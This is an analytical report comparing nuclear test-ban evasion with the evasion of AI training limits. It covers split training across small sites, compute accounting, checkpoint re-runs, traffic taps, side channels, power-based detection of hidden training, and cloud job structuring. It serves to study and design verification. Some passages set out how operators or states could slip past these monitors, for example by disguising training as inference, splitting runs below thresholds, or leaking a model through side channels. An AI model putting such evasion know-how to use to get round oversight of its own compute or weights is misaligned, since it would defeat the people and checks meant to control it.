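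The updates are also very large. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, an update is 200 gigabytes. A data-centre connection of 400 gigabits per second can transfer that in four seconds, but a household connection of 100 megabits per second would take almost four and a half hours. Since a training step can take just seconds, chips at separate sites with ordinary connections would spend nearly all their time waiting.

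Low-communication training reduces the waiting. Each site, or small group of sites, trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sending one combined update, usually compressed. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often make exchanges up to 500 times less frequent. Spread over 500 steps, the four and a half hours come to about half a minute per step, and compression can make this much shorter.

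But training separately makes the computing less productive. The copies see different data and gradually diverge. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares this to walkers descending two parallel valleys, where the point halfway between them may be on top of a hill. Averaging the copies can produce a worse model than either copy, and the loss tends to grow with the number of copies. A small site also has limited memory, so it can hold only a small model. Beyond a certain point, training that model for longer improves it much less than the same computing would improve a larger one.

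Developers have lawful reasons to accept some of these losses. Kryś and colleagues note that companies trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, and they expect power shortages at single locations to make this more common. Start-ups also use low-communication methods to combine chips owned by different people. Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it and "decentralised" if a community contributes the chips without a central coordinator.

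A secret run would probably be distributed across sites under one operator, because a decentralised project that lets strangers join would also let the monitor join. A decentralised run would be easier to notice but perhaps harder to stop, since no single operator could switch it off. A monitor can't treat split training alone as evidence of cheating.

### The largest published runs

The largest well-documented run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B (2026)*, which appeared in March, describes how contributors trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving as they liked. The developers compressed the updates by a factor of more than 146, and they say the model is competitive with models of similar scale trained in ordinary data centres. Rahman compares it with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released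 in 2023, so it was well behind the best models of 2026.

Rahman puts the run at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. But decentralised training has grown fast. The decentralised models that Kryś and colleagues described in 2025 had about 10 billion parameters and did worse on tests than ordinary models of similar size.

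A competitor disputes the record. 0G Labs (2026) said in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile, and had begun to retrain it publicly. More parameters don't necessarily mean a larger run, because total FLOP also depends on the amount of data. Rahman, writing after the press release, still lists Covenant-72B as the largest published run in the main family of low-communication methods.

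In June 2026, the start-up Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of chips of different kinds, some of them from gaming computers, according to *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, an opinion piece Fair Observer published in late July 2026. The piece still lists the 72-billion-parameter run as the record for size.

### Could split training exceed a treaty's limits?

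The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make owners register any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, the figure used earlier, a site just below that limit would need about five years to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP by itself. The registration limit therefore serves much the same purpose as a detection threshold, as long as small sites don't cooperate.

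Rahman, who works at the same institute as Scher and colleagues, built a simulator of training split across small sites. It suggests that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using only sites below the registration limit, but would lose more efficiency as the number of sites grew.

This conclusion goes far beyond what anyone has tested. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies. The simulated runs involve models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

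The Covenant-72B run showed that ordinary internet connections are good enough for training a model of that size, but its sites were slightly too large to test the case that worries Rahman. Each contributor used eight Nvidia B200 chips, which equal about 18 H100s by Rahman's figures for that generation of chip, so every contributor would have had to register under the draft.

Some of the simulator's assumptions also favour the evader. It assumes that good new training data is unlimited and that the project stays hidden for up to two years, and it leaves out delays from sites that finish late. Rahman says that six months would still be enough to exceed the thresholds by a wide margin, and that known techniques can deal with late sites. The methods also keep improving. After the Covenant-72B results, Rahman raised the simulator's assumption about how much developers could compress updates from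 16-fold to 150-fold.

### Bandwidth, traffic and memory

The draft treaty bans hidden runs split in this way, because it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a monitor may still be unable to enforce the ban. If an inspector found one small site, its operators could deny that it was part of anything larger.

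Rahman rated six possible countermeasures on the assumption that governments put them in place:

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
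| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Slower connections would make split training more expensive. But a fast connection costs very little compared with the chips at even a small site, and there are too many broadband customers to check them all. Low-communication training would still work at somewhat lower speeds, so to make a real difference a government would have to limit ordinary households to speeds far below what they have now. Rahman thinks no government could realistically introduce this measure, despite its high rating against private developers.

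Traffic monitoring fails because most internet traffic is encrypted, so a monitor can see how much data moves and where it goes, but not what it contains. A small training site also needs less speed than the average American household connection provides, so its connection needn't stand out. Rahman calls for more research into whether any kind of traffic analysis would work, but thinks evaders have the advantage.

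The number of connections adds to the difficulty. Suppose a monitor watches 100 million connections, and 500 belong to a hidden run. Even if its test recognises all 500 and wrongly flags only one innocent connection in a thousand, it will produce about 100,000 false alarms, and only about one flagged connection in 200 will belong to the hidden run. Software that recognises training from power use and network activity also becomes less accurate when the work is spread across several providers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

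Rahman recommends registering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory, which would set the memory limit at 1,280 gigabytes. Computing power determines how quickly a site can train a model, and memory limits how large the model can be. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so without the memory limit, a site could stay below the limit on computing power while holding a much larger model than the treaty's drafters had in mind.

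Rahman estimates that this would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could train alone from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A developer could accept a smaller model, which gains less and less from further training, or divide one model among several sites, which would then have to exchange data far more often. For a model of the same quality, the developer would need about five times as many sites. Rahman puts the extra cost at about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP, whereas MIRI's post, from about a month earlier, said the cost would nearly double.

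Rahman acknowledges that the threshold wouldn't prevent split training. Its main benefit is forcing developers to use more sites, which means more purchases, buildings and staff, any of which could reveal the project.

Rahman considers the burden on everyone else small, because research workstations and standard servers are well below the limit. This is true of a server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. But by Rahman's figures, eight of Nvidia's next-generation chips have about 1,500 gigabytes, and they exceed the computing limit as well. A fixed limit would therefore cover more ordinary servers as laboratories replace their equipment. The monitor would have to either check many more harmless owners or raise the limit, which would allow larger unregistered sites.

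### Where the comparison fails

Neither Rahman nor the National Research Council compares split training with decoupling, so this comparison is inferred from the evidence on each. In both cases, an evader tries to keep what a monitor can observe below a threshold, which requires extra equipment and effort. An important difference is what happens when the monitor's sensors improve.

A cavity can weaken an explosion's seismic signal only by a limited amount, so if seismologists can detect an explosion a tenth as large as before, the evader has to test at about a tenth of the yield. Denser seismic networks were a good answer to decoupling because the evader could not keep the same yield by adding sites. If a monitor of AI training became able to find sites a tenth as large, the developer could still aim for the same model by using at least ten times as many sites, plus more to make up for the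 lost efficiency.

Better detection would still help against split training, but mostly by making the project larger and harder to run. With the independent 1% risk per site from the earlier example, the chance that every site stays hidden falls from 37% with 100 sites to less than 1% with 500. A decoupled test uses one cavity at one underground site, whereas a split run repeats many of the same risks at every location. Splitting also wastes computing power, so the run needs more chips overall, which makes a chip registry more useful. Rahman expects the staff to grow with the number of sites, which would give whistleblower programmes more people to reach.

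These advantages are much weaker against a government. In Rahman's table, no countermeasure rates above medium against states, and whistleblower programmes rate low. One security service could protect all the sites, so the risks at different sites wouldn't be independent. A test-ban monitor can still observe a secretive state using seismometers in neighbouring countries, but a monitor of AI training has no comparable sensor for a few chips in an ordinary building.

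Inspectors also have no equivalent of the salt map to narrow their search for a split training run. Such a run needs electricity, internet connections and rooms for the chips, which are available in almost any city. Universities and companies have many innocent reasons to own a small cluster, so finding one would not raise suspicion the way an unexplained seismic signal from a salt dome does. Discovering one site of a split run could still expose others if its records or staff reveal them. But Rahman warns that some newer methods can continue training after losing a site, so inspectors would need to visit the suspected sites at the same time.

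Early calculations exaggerated what a cavity could do, and the tests at Azgir and in Mississippi made decoupling look less useful to an evader. Split training has come to look more useful, because Covenant-72B did better than Rahman originally assumed. Further experiments on split training may change the estimates again, and they are much easier to carry out than nuclear tests. Scientists have data from only three decoupled nuclear explosions, the data from one are of uncertain quality, and the moratorium on testing rules out further tests. By contrast, a monitor could legally train an authorised model across many small sites and ask a separate team to find them using only the records and sensors that a treaty would allow.

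## Explosions masked by mine blasts and training hidden among commercial workloads

Masking gives the signal of a nuclear test an innocent explanation instead of weakening it. The state fires its device at about the same time and place as a lawful explosion and hopes that analysts see only one event. Mines are the obvious cover because they regularly set off large, legal explosions. In the AI version, the operator or a customer of a commercial data centre trains a forbidden model on some of the chips. In both cases the monitor knows where to look but has to decide whether the lawful activity explains everything that happens there.

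### What a mine blast can hide

The mining industry calls a blast large if it uses more than 50 tons of explosive. According to the National Research Council, American mines fire about 30 of these a day and several blasts of around a kiloton each month. In the early 1990s, some people worried that so many blasts would overwhelm the monitoring system.

That concern faded because of how miners use explosives. To break rock, they divide the charge into many small units, typically of less than 100 kilograms, and fire them in sequence, which takes tens of seconds in the largest blasts. A nuclear device releases its energy almost at once, so it produces a single strong seismic pulse. The signal from a mine blast lasts much longer and is only about as strong as one of the small charges would produce. A survey of blasting in the former Soviet Union found that firing in sequence usually made the signal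 30 to 100 times weaker, although at a few sites it was only about three times weaker.

A nuclear test therefore tends to stand out from the mine blast around it unless the test is very small. In a 1993 study that the National Research Council relies on, Smith compared recordings of mine blasts and single explosions, and concluded that to stay hidden, an explosion should not exceed 10% of the total explosive. The largest routine mine blasts have a magnitude of about 3.9, the same as an ordinary nuclear explosion of roughly 200 to 600 tons, depending on the geology, so 10% would be 20 to 60 tons. The Council's summary sets a looser limit of a few hundred tons or less.

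Records of a mine's past blasts also help monitors. In the international network's bulletins for 2007 and 2008, the Council found only six regions where mines regularly produced events above magnitude 3.5, all with large open pits that are easy to see in satellite images. Analysts can compare each new signal with hundreds of earlier ones from the same place. They can also check for infrasound, which surface blasts produce and deeply buried explosions do not. Deep mines rarely fire more than 10 tons of explosives at once, because the vibrations could damage their tunnels, so a large deep explosion would be unusual even at a busy mine.

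The treaty encourages states to report chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, but a state that doesn't report one has not broken the treaty. The treaty also has a procedure for asking about doubtful events. The US Geological Survey publishes a list of American mine blasts detected by seismometers, and Russia and China have provided information about some of their largest. Such reports give the monitor a time, place and size to compare with the signal.

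### Compute accounting

For AI, Baker and colleagues propose a much more demanding notice. Operators of large data centres would have to declare what their chips did and back this up with the models, data and code. Because these are valuable trade secrets, a small group of computers secured by both sides would check the records in place of human inspectors and output only a brief result, such as "pass" or "fail".

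For compute accounting, the monitor needs to know how many chips there are and how long they were active, which it could learn from electricity meters on the servers. It also needs the number of operations in the declared work. In the simplest version, the monitor then calculates how many chip-hours the work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

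Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. If the meters show many more chip-hours than the declared work accounts for, the operator has to explain the rest.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The total is

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

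A 5% accounting error leaves about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained. That is enough for a training run that exceeds the 10^24 ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues, but not the EU's 10^25 threshold.

A monitor could easily make an error of this size. If it assumes 40% utilisation but the operator achieves 42%, the declared work takes only about 95% of the expected time. The operator could use the other 5% for undeclared work, and the declared work would still appear to account for all the hours. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues propose that the monitor assume a high utilisation. But an honest operator with less efficient software would then have unexplained hours and might be falsely accused.

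The table applies the same assumptions to sites of different sizes.

| Chips | Computing in 90 days (FLOP) | Unexplained at 5% error (FLOP) | Largest error that rules out a 10^24 run | Largest error that rules out a 10^25 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 32% | Site too small for such a run |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.2% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 0.32% | 3.2% |

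The limits are fixed numbers of operations, so larger sites need more precise accounting. The monitor should also add up unexplained computation across periods, because a training run can resume from a saved copy. At the 10,000-chip site, a 5% error in each of four quarters would leave about 6 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained.

Nobody knows yet whether an error of 3% is achievable. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the chips and the software. The monitor could instead estimate the number of operations from power use, by multiplying the energy the chips use by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. But that efficiency depends on things like the number format, clock speed and temperature. Even the weather can matter. Meta noticed that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

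The operator might also exaggerate the declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the monitor look for duplicate entries and pointless calculations, and ask for intermediate results that would be hard to produce without doing the work. They consider pointless calculations the hardest to rule out. The full method is still a proposal. Keeping its errors small might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

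### Re-running a sample of the declared work

Accounting only helps if the declared work actually happened, and Baker and colleagues describe a way to check this by repeating small parts of it. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The monitor would pick two consecutive checkpoints at random, load the earlier one on secured computers, and repeat the training between them with the declared code and data. The result should match the later checkpoint. For inference, the monitor would re-run a random sample of customers' requests and compare the new answers with the originals.

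The sample can be small. If a fraction f of the recorded segments is false, and the monitor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the segments are false, checking 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are false, the same chance requires about 300 checks. The number of checks needed is almost the same however long the record is, so the monitor would repeat only a tiny part of the work in a large run.

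An honest record may not match a rerun perfectly, because chips can add numbers in a slightly different order each time and the rounding differences build up. The monitor has to allow some variation, but if it allows too much, a false record could pass. In the experiments Baker and colleagues cite, the natural variation during training was small compared with the signs of cheating. They think operators could remove most of the variation from inference with little overhead.

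The monitor would find it harder to rule out a record that reproduces correctly but took much less computing to make than the operator claims. One defence is to make the operator start from random values and use the training data in a random order, both of which the monitor can verify. Another is to test whether each checkpoint does especially well on the data most recently used to train it, as a genuine one should. An operator might also join records from different runs. Random checks would probably miss the few joins, so the monitor would need a test that takes little enough computing to apply to every segment.

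Researchers have tried some of these defences, but only in limited experiments. Random data order also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data during training, because the data don't exist at the start. A successful re-run only shows that the declared work was real. The operator may have done other work too, so the monitor also needs accounting.

### A record of all traffic

A hidden training run is of little use to the operator if nothing from it can leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device to record everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. It would work roughly as follows:

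1. Network taps copy all the traffic on every cable in or out of the site.
2. The device computes a hash of the traffic, which is a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the data.
3. The monitor receives the hashes and the times, but not the traffic itself. The operator has to keep the traffic.
4. Later, the monitor picks some hashes and asks for the matching data. The operator sends the data to secured computers, which compute the hashes again and compare them.
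5. The secured computers then re-run the declared work to see whether it produces the same traffic.

If the hashes differ, the stored data are not what passed through the cable. Tampering or a faulty disk could be the reason, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate. If the hashes match but the declared work does not produce that traffic, the operator has sent or received something it did not declare.

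The operator also needs protection, because a dishonest monitor could use the device to steal a model. The design splits the light in the optical cable that carries the hashes, so the operator can see exactly what the monitor receives. Neither side has to trust a chip supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration version.

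Taps at the edge of a site don't directly prevent secret work inside it. A tap between servers would reveal more, but at 100 gigabytes per second, according to Baker and colleagues, it would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. The monitor could therefore keep only random samples or would have to process the data immediately. Taps between individual chips would have to handle even more data and would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Nobody yet has a complete method for proving from such data that a group of chips ran only the declared program.

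Taps are also useless if data can bypass them. Computers give off radio waves, sound and small electrical disturbances, any of which could carry a message. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines how far a monitor could limit such leaks against an operator that will cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. The maximum rate of a channel follows from a standard result in information theory:

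C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the number of bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A monitor can lower C by blocking the signal or adding noise.

MIRI suggests that the monitor tolerate leaks of a few thousand bits per second, which is much cheaper than trying to seal the site completely. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters (at one byte each) would take more than three years. That rate is also far too low to link chips for ordinary training. Text could still get out, so the limit is a better defence against stealing or moving a hidden model than against getting a few answers out of one.

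MIRI estimates that the parts for the necessary shielding, filters and sensors would cost less than 1% as much as the chips and other equipment they protect. This estimate comes from a three-week survey of published research and assumes a guarded building with regular inspections. Nobody has tested the whole arrangement against a skilled opponent.

### Telling training from inference

During training, the chips' power use rises and falls regularly with each step. During inference, it depends on customers' requests and is usually less regular. A monitor might therefore recognise training from an electricity meter without seeing any code or data.

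Researchers have tested this more thoroughly than most of the other tools. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports measurements of a single Nvidia H200 chip's power use, taken with a probe 10 million times a second. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. The researchers' software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. The update at the end of each training step was especially recognisable.

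The experimenters then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. Before each test, they prepared the detector for the other disguises but not the one being tested. The detector still caught training at least 99% of the time for three of the four disguises.

An accuracy of 97% may not be enough for a large site. If that rate held for every chip in a data centre with 10,000 chips, checking each one once would mislabel about 300. Repeated checks would help if the errors were random. Looking at groups of chips would also help, since a large training run uses many at once. But if the software consistently misclassifies some lawful program as training, repeating the check won't remove the false alarm.

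A meter for the whole building would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training in the total power use of a simulated data centre. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of the training runs that were supposed to be inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method needed only two power readings a second.

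Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight strategies that an operator might use to evade detection, and only one worked. In its strongest form, it hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. But over a whole day, the detection method detected at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, a model trained with this strategy needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same quality, which would make a hidden run easier to find through compute accounting.

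These results are encouraging for a monitor, but they come from simulated power data. A real building also has cooling equipment and many customers whose work starts and stops at different times. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a monitor that checked 1,000 innocent sites every day would get about one false alarm a day. It would need a quick way to resolve them, such as re-running some of the declared work from that day.

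Another approach uses the chip's own reports of its activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier trained on more than 1,400 records covering over 100 hours. Of the 93 training programs in the collection, 59 were disguised as something else. This method needs no extra sensors, but an operator that controls the software could falsify or replay the reports. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a way to rely less on these reports. The monitor runs small tasks on the chip and times them, because a chip that is busy with other work responds more slowly.

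None of these measurements can identify the model. Baker and colleagues consider distinguishing training from inference too coarse a check to verify compliance by itself, since it does not show whether a training run is the authorised one. A more precise check would start from the declared workload. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this idea to the electric current a chip draws, using recordings from an H200 that include training hidden within declared inference.

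The distinction between training and inference may not last. Reinforcement learning blurs it because much of that process is inference. Ansari warns that training and inference may come to look more alike as their designs converge, and that developers can increasingly improve a model's performance by using more computing when it answers. A rule that limits only training would then miss some of the activity it was meant to control, even if a monitor could still tell training from inference.

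### Customers who divide their work

In a cloud data centre, the cheater may be a customer rather than the operator. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers a developer that splits a large training run into pieces, each too small to report, and places them with different cloud providers. The paper compares this with splitting a bank transfer to avoid the reporting rules against money laundering. Its solution also resembles banking practice. Providers would verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a central regulator, using identifiers instead of names.

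Seferis and Fist's method has two stages. The provider first checks each job's total operations, its speed, and the rate at which its servers exchange data. It labels the job as training if all three exceed set limits, and as "potentially training" if only some do. The limit on operations is deliberately set below the legal threshold because many small jobs may belong to one large run. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest flagging jobs from 10^24.

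In the second stage, the provider or regulator adds up each customer's flagged jobs, combining jobs that follow one another and simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. Suppose a customer runs ten jobs of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in succession at several providers. No single job reaches 10^26, but they total 2 × 10^26, so the customer faces an inspection. The provider or regulator also considers speed, so a developer can't avoid inspection just by spreading the work over a somewhat longer period.

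Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job can only add activity to it. A developer can generate fake internet traffic to make training resemble a customer service, but the training still needs the same computing. A mine blast is poor cover for a similar reason, since setting off more explosives does not remove the pulse from the nuclear device. This comparison is an inference from the two arguments, and it works better for the total amount of computing than for its pattern, because the power experiments show that a developer can sometimes change how training looks.

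The method raises many false alarms so that it misses fewer training runs. A large weather simulation might count as "potentially training", and someone would have to check it. Seferis and Fist think this is manageable because fewer than ten cloud providers can host the largest runs. The method would fail if a developer could train the pieces of a model with almost no communication between them.

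That possibility looks less remote than it did when they made their argument. They pointed out that published trials of low-communication training had used only four sites with eight H100s each, and models of up to a billion parameters. Developers have since used the method to train Covenant-72B, a model 72 times as large. If developers compressed a 200-gigabyte update as much as that project did, it would shrink to about 1.4 gigabytes. A limit on data exchange low enough to catch this would also catch many lawful customers who move that much data between clouds.

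Seferis and Fist argue that the method should work, but they did not test it on real cloud records. Providers already collect most of the measurements it needs, but they share them only to a limited extent. Because the method adds up work by customer, customer checks would also have to link accounts that one developer holds under different names. These checks are of little use against a government that controls the cloud provider, since the provider could leave the job out of its records.

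### Physical evidence and the operator's own records

Test-ban monitors can rely on physics that an evader cannot change. A mine collapse pulls the surrounding rock inwards and an explosion pushes it outwards, so their seismic waves have opposite polarity. Some collapses in 1995 looked like explosions at first, but seismologists have since developed a reliable way to distinguish the two, according to the National Research Council. A state can choose when to fire its device and how deep to bury it, but it cannot alter the seismic data that a neighbouring country records.

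A data centre's operator controls the software that records which programs ran, for how long and for which customer. Chips could sign these records using built-in security features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined state. They note that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and AMD.

An operator has only partial control over what power measurements show. Training a model uses energy, and a sealed meter outside the chip would record that energy even if the operator falsified the logs. But the operator writes the program, so it has some control over how power use varies from moment to moment. A nuclear tester has no such control over the pulse from an explosion. Total energy use is therefore stronger evidence than the pattern of use, though less specific, because lawful work uses energy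 too.

On the other hand, inspectors can put instruments inside a data centre, while a test-ban monitor can't put sensors in every mine in case someone tests a bomb there. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could fit meters to the servers and taps to the cables, then ask the operator to show how the declared work produced the readings, whereas a seismologist can't ask a mine to repeat last month's blast. Inspectors can also re-examine the evidence later, as seismologists do with old recordings. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping programs in secure storage until better tests are available, which might deter an operator that could pass today's tests.

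All this depends on the operator's consent, and the tools are less independent than they seem. Accounting relies on re-runs to confirm the declared work, and may use the same power sensors as the software that recognises training. An operator who falsified those sensors could evade both checks at once, so a monitor can't estimate the chance of evading both by multiplying the chances of evading each one.

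The National Research Council expects more precise timing of charges to make many large mine blasts seismically smaller, which would leave less room to hide a test. But data centres are getting larger, and the same percentage error can hide more computing at a larger site. At 100,000 chips, a monitor enforcing a 10^24 FLOP ceiling through accounting alone would have to explain 99.7% of the computing. It is hard to see how it could do that when chip speeds vary by 1% or 2% over a day. Accounting could more plausibly enforce a limit of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP at sites of that size, while a lower ceiling would depend on recognising the training itself or catching the results as they leave the site.

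## Remote sites and the power and heat of a hidden data centre

A state might also try to evade a test ban by testing a nuclear device where few instruments would detect it, or where nobody could prove whose device it was. The middle of an ocean seems to offer both advantages. Test-ban planners responded by spreading stations around the globe and using several kinds of sensor, which works well for detecting an explosion but less well for attributing it to a state. A monitor of AI training faces the same two tasks when a data centre is in a remote place or a foreign country, but has to use other evidence, mainly heat, electricity, buildings and paperwork.

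### Explosions in distant places

Sound travels efficiently through the deep ocean, so a few stations can monitor most of it. The international network has only six underwater stations and five seismic stations on islands for this purpose. According to the National Research Council, with help from the ordinary seismic stations, they can detect a 10-ton explosion in any sea and an explosion of less than one ton in most of the world's oceans.

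These stations can't distinguish a nuclear explosion in water from a chemical one. But the network locates only a handful of purely underwater events each year, so analysts would study any large one closely. A nuclear test would also release a lot of radioactive material into the water and air. An evader would therefore have less cover in a quiet ocean than in a busy mining region.

The CTBTO has calculated that the radionuclide stations have, on average, about a 97% chance of detecting particles from a one-kiloton atmospheric explosion within two weeks. In a few places in the oceans near the equator, the chance is only 30% to 90%. Infrasound stations can fill some of these gaps. In 2011, the 42 working stations could detect a one-kiloton explosion across 80% of the Earth's surface, and the Council expected the full network of 60 to cover 90% to 95%. The United States also uses satellites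 to look for the flash.

Remote sites also make it harder for the monitor to keep its equipment running. By 2010, two of the six underwater stations had stopped working. One was at the Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean, where remoteness and harsh conditions had caused trouble for years. The other, off Chile, had been destroyed by a tsunami.

The National Academy of Sciences thought that monitors would probably detect and locate a nuclear test at sea or in the air but might struggle to identify the state responsible. An underground test leaves a shaft or tunnel on some state's territory that inspectors can look for, whereas a ship or plane leaves no such evidence. Radioactive debris could help identify the state, because it may reveal a type of device that a particular country uses. The evader would also have to be confident that nobody had tracked its ship or plane or intercepted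 its messages.

In the best-known doubtful case, an American satellite recorded a double flash over the far southern ocean in September 1979. A double flash is typical of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but no state has admitted to a test there, and experts still disagree about what the satellite detected.

### Why a data centre gives off heat

A chip uses electricity to switch billions of tiny circuits, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts therefore has to get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat for as long as it runs:

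heat released ≈ electricity used = N × p × k

Here N is the number of H100-equivalents, p is the power each one needs, including its share of the server, and k, typically between 1.2 and 1.5, allows for cooling and other overheads.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The figure comes from Nvidia's data sheet for a server, so it excludes the power needed to cool the building. Removing that much heat by evaporation alone would take about 4,700 cubic metres of water a day, or nearly two Olympic swimming pools.

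A data centre's power use and heat output shrink in proportion to its size. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably too little to be useful for finding a secret data centre.

Newer chips need less power for the same work. Estimates from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that maps large AI data centres, imply that three of the biggest sites (Colossus 2 in Memphis, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta) need 81 to 85 megawatts per 100,000 H100-equivalents, before cooling. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs on the company's own chips, still needs about 127 megawatts for the same capacity.

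The power needed per H100-equivalent is likely to keep falling. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Nebraska now has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power, and projects 904,000 and 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028. That would reduce the power per H100-equivalent from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44 in two years, or by a factor of roughly 1.6 a year. Scher and Thiergart cite the same rate of improvement for chips in general.

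The table applies these figures to the runs discussed earlier, again assuming that each run takes 90 days and that the chips work at 40% of their peak speed. It leaves out cooling.

| Training run | H100-equivalents | Power with H100s | Power at typical large sites in 2026 | Power at the rate projected for Omaha in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 420 kW | 270 kW | 140 kW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.2 MW | 2.7 MW | 1.4 MW |
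| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 42 MW | 27 MW | 14 MW |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 130 MW | 83 MW | 44 MW |

A run at the ceiling proposed in the draft treaty needs 270 kilowatts, about as much power as a large supermarket. A run at the EU's threshold needs 2.7 megawatts, about as much as a big hospital. Only the runs in the last two rows need a site that would be unusual in a commercial district.

For AI, a thinly monitored place is mostly one with few public records and few people who would report what they see. Seismologists can monitor a large country for nuclear tests from outside its borders, because seismic waves lose little strength between about 2,000 and 9,000 kilometres from an explosion. Nobody can detect a data centre's heat at that distance except from above, but satellites pass over deserts as well as cities, and a large new building with its own power line is more conspicuous in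 empty country.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute finds and measures data centres. Its researchers start with news reports, company announcements, databases and social media, then look for the site on satellite images. Three features together distinguish large AI data centres from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

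The researchers then count the cooling units and measure their size and fans. A statistical model, which they built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove. They calculate the power of the computing equipment as

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because lights and power supplies also produce heat. To estimate computing capacity from power, the researchers also need to know the type of chip, which they usually infer from the owner's purchases at the time.

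One building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and an estimated total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The flow of water through the towers, as given in a permit, implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

Most estimates are less exact than this one. Depending on how the operator runs the equipment, the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. In practice, Epoch AI has found smaller errors and expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But the researchers adjusted the model to fit some of the data they used to check it, so errors could be larger at an unfamiliar kind of site.

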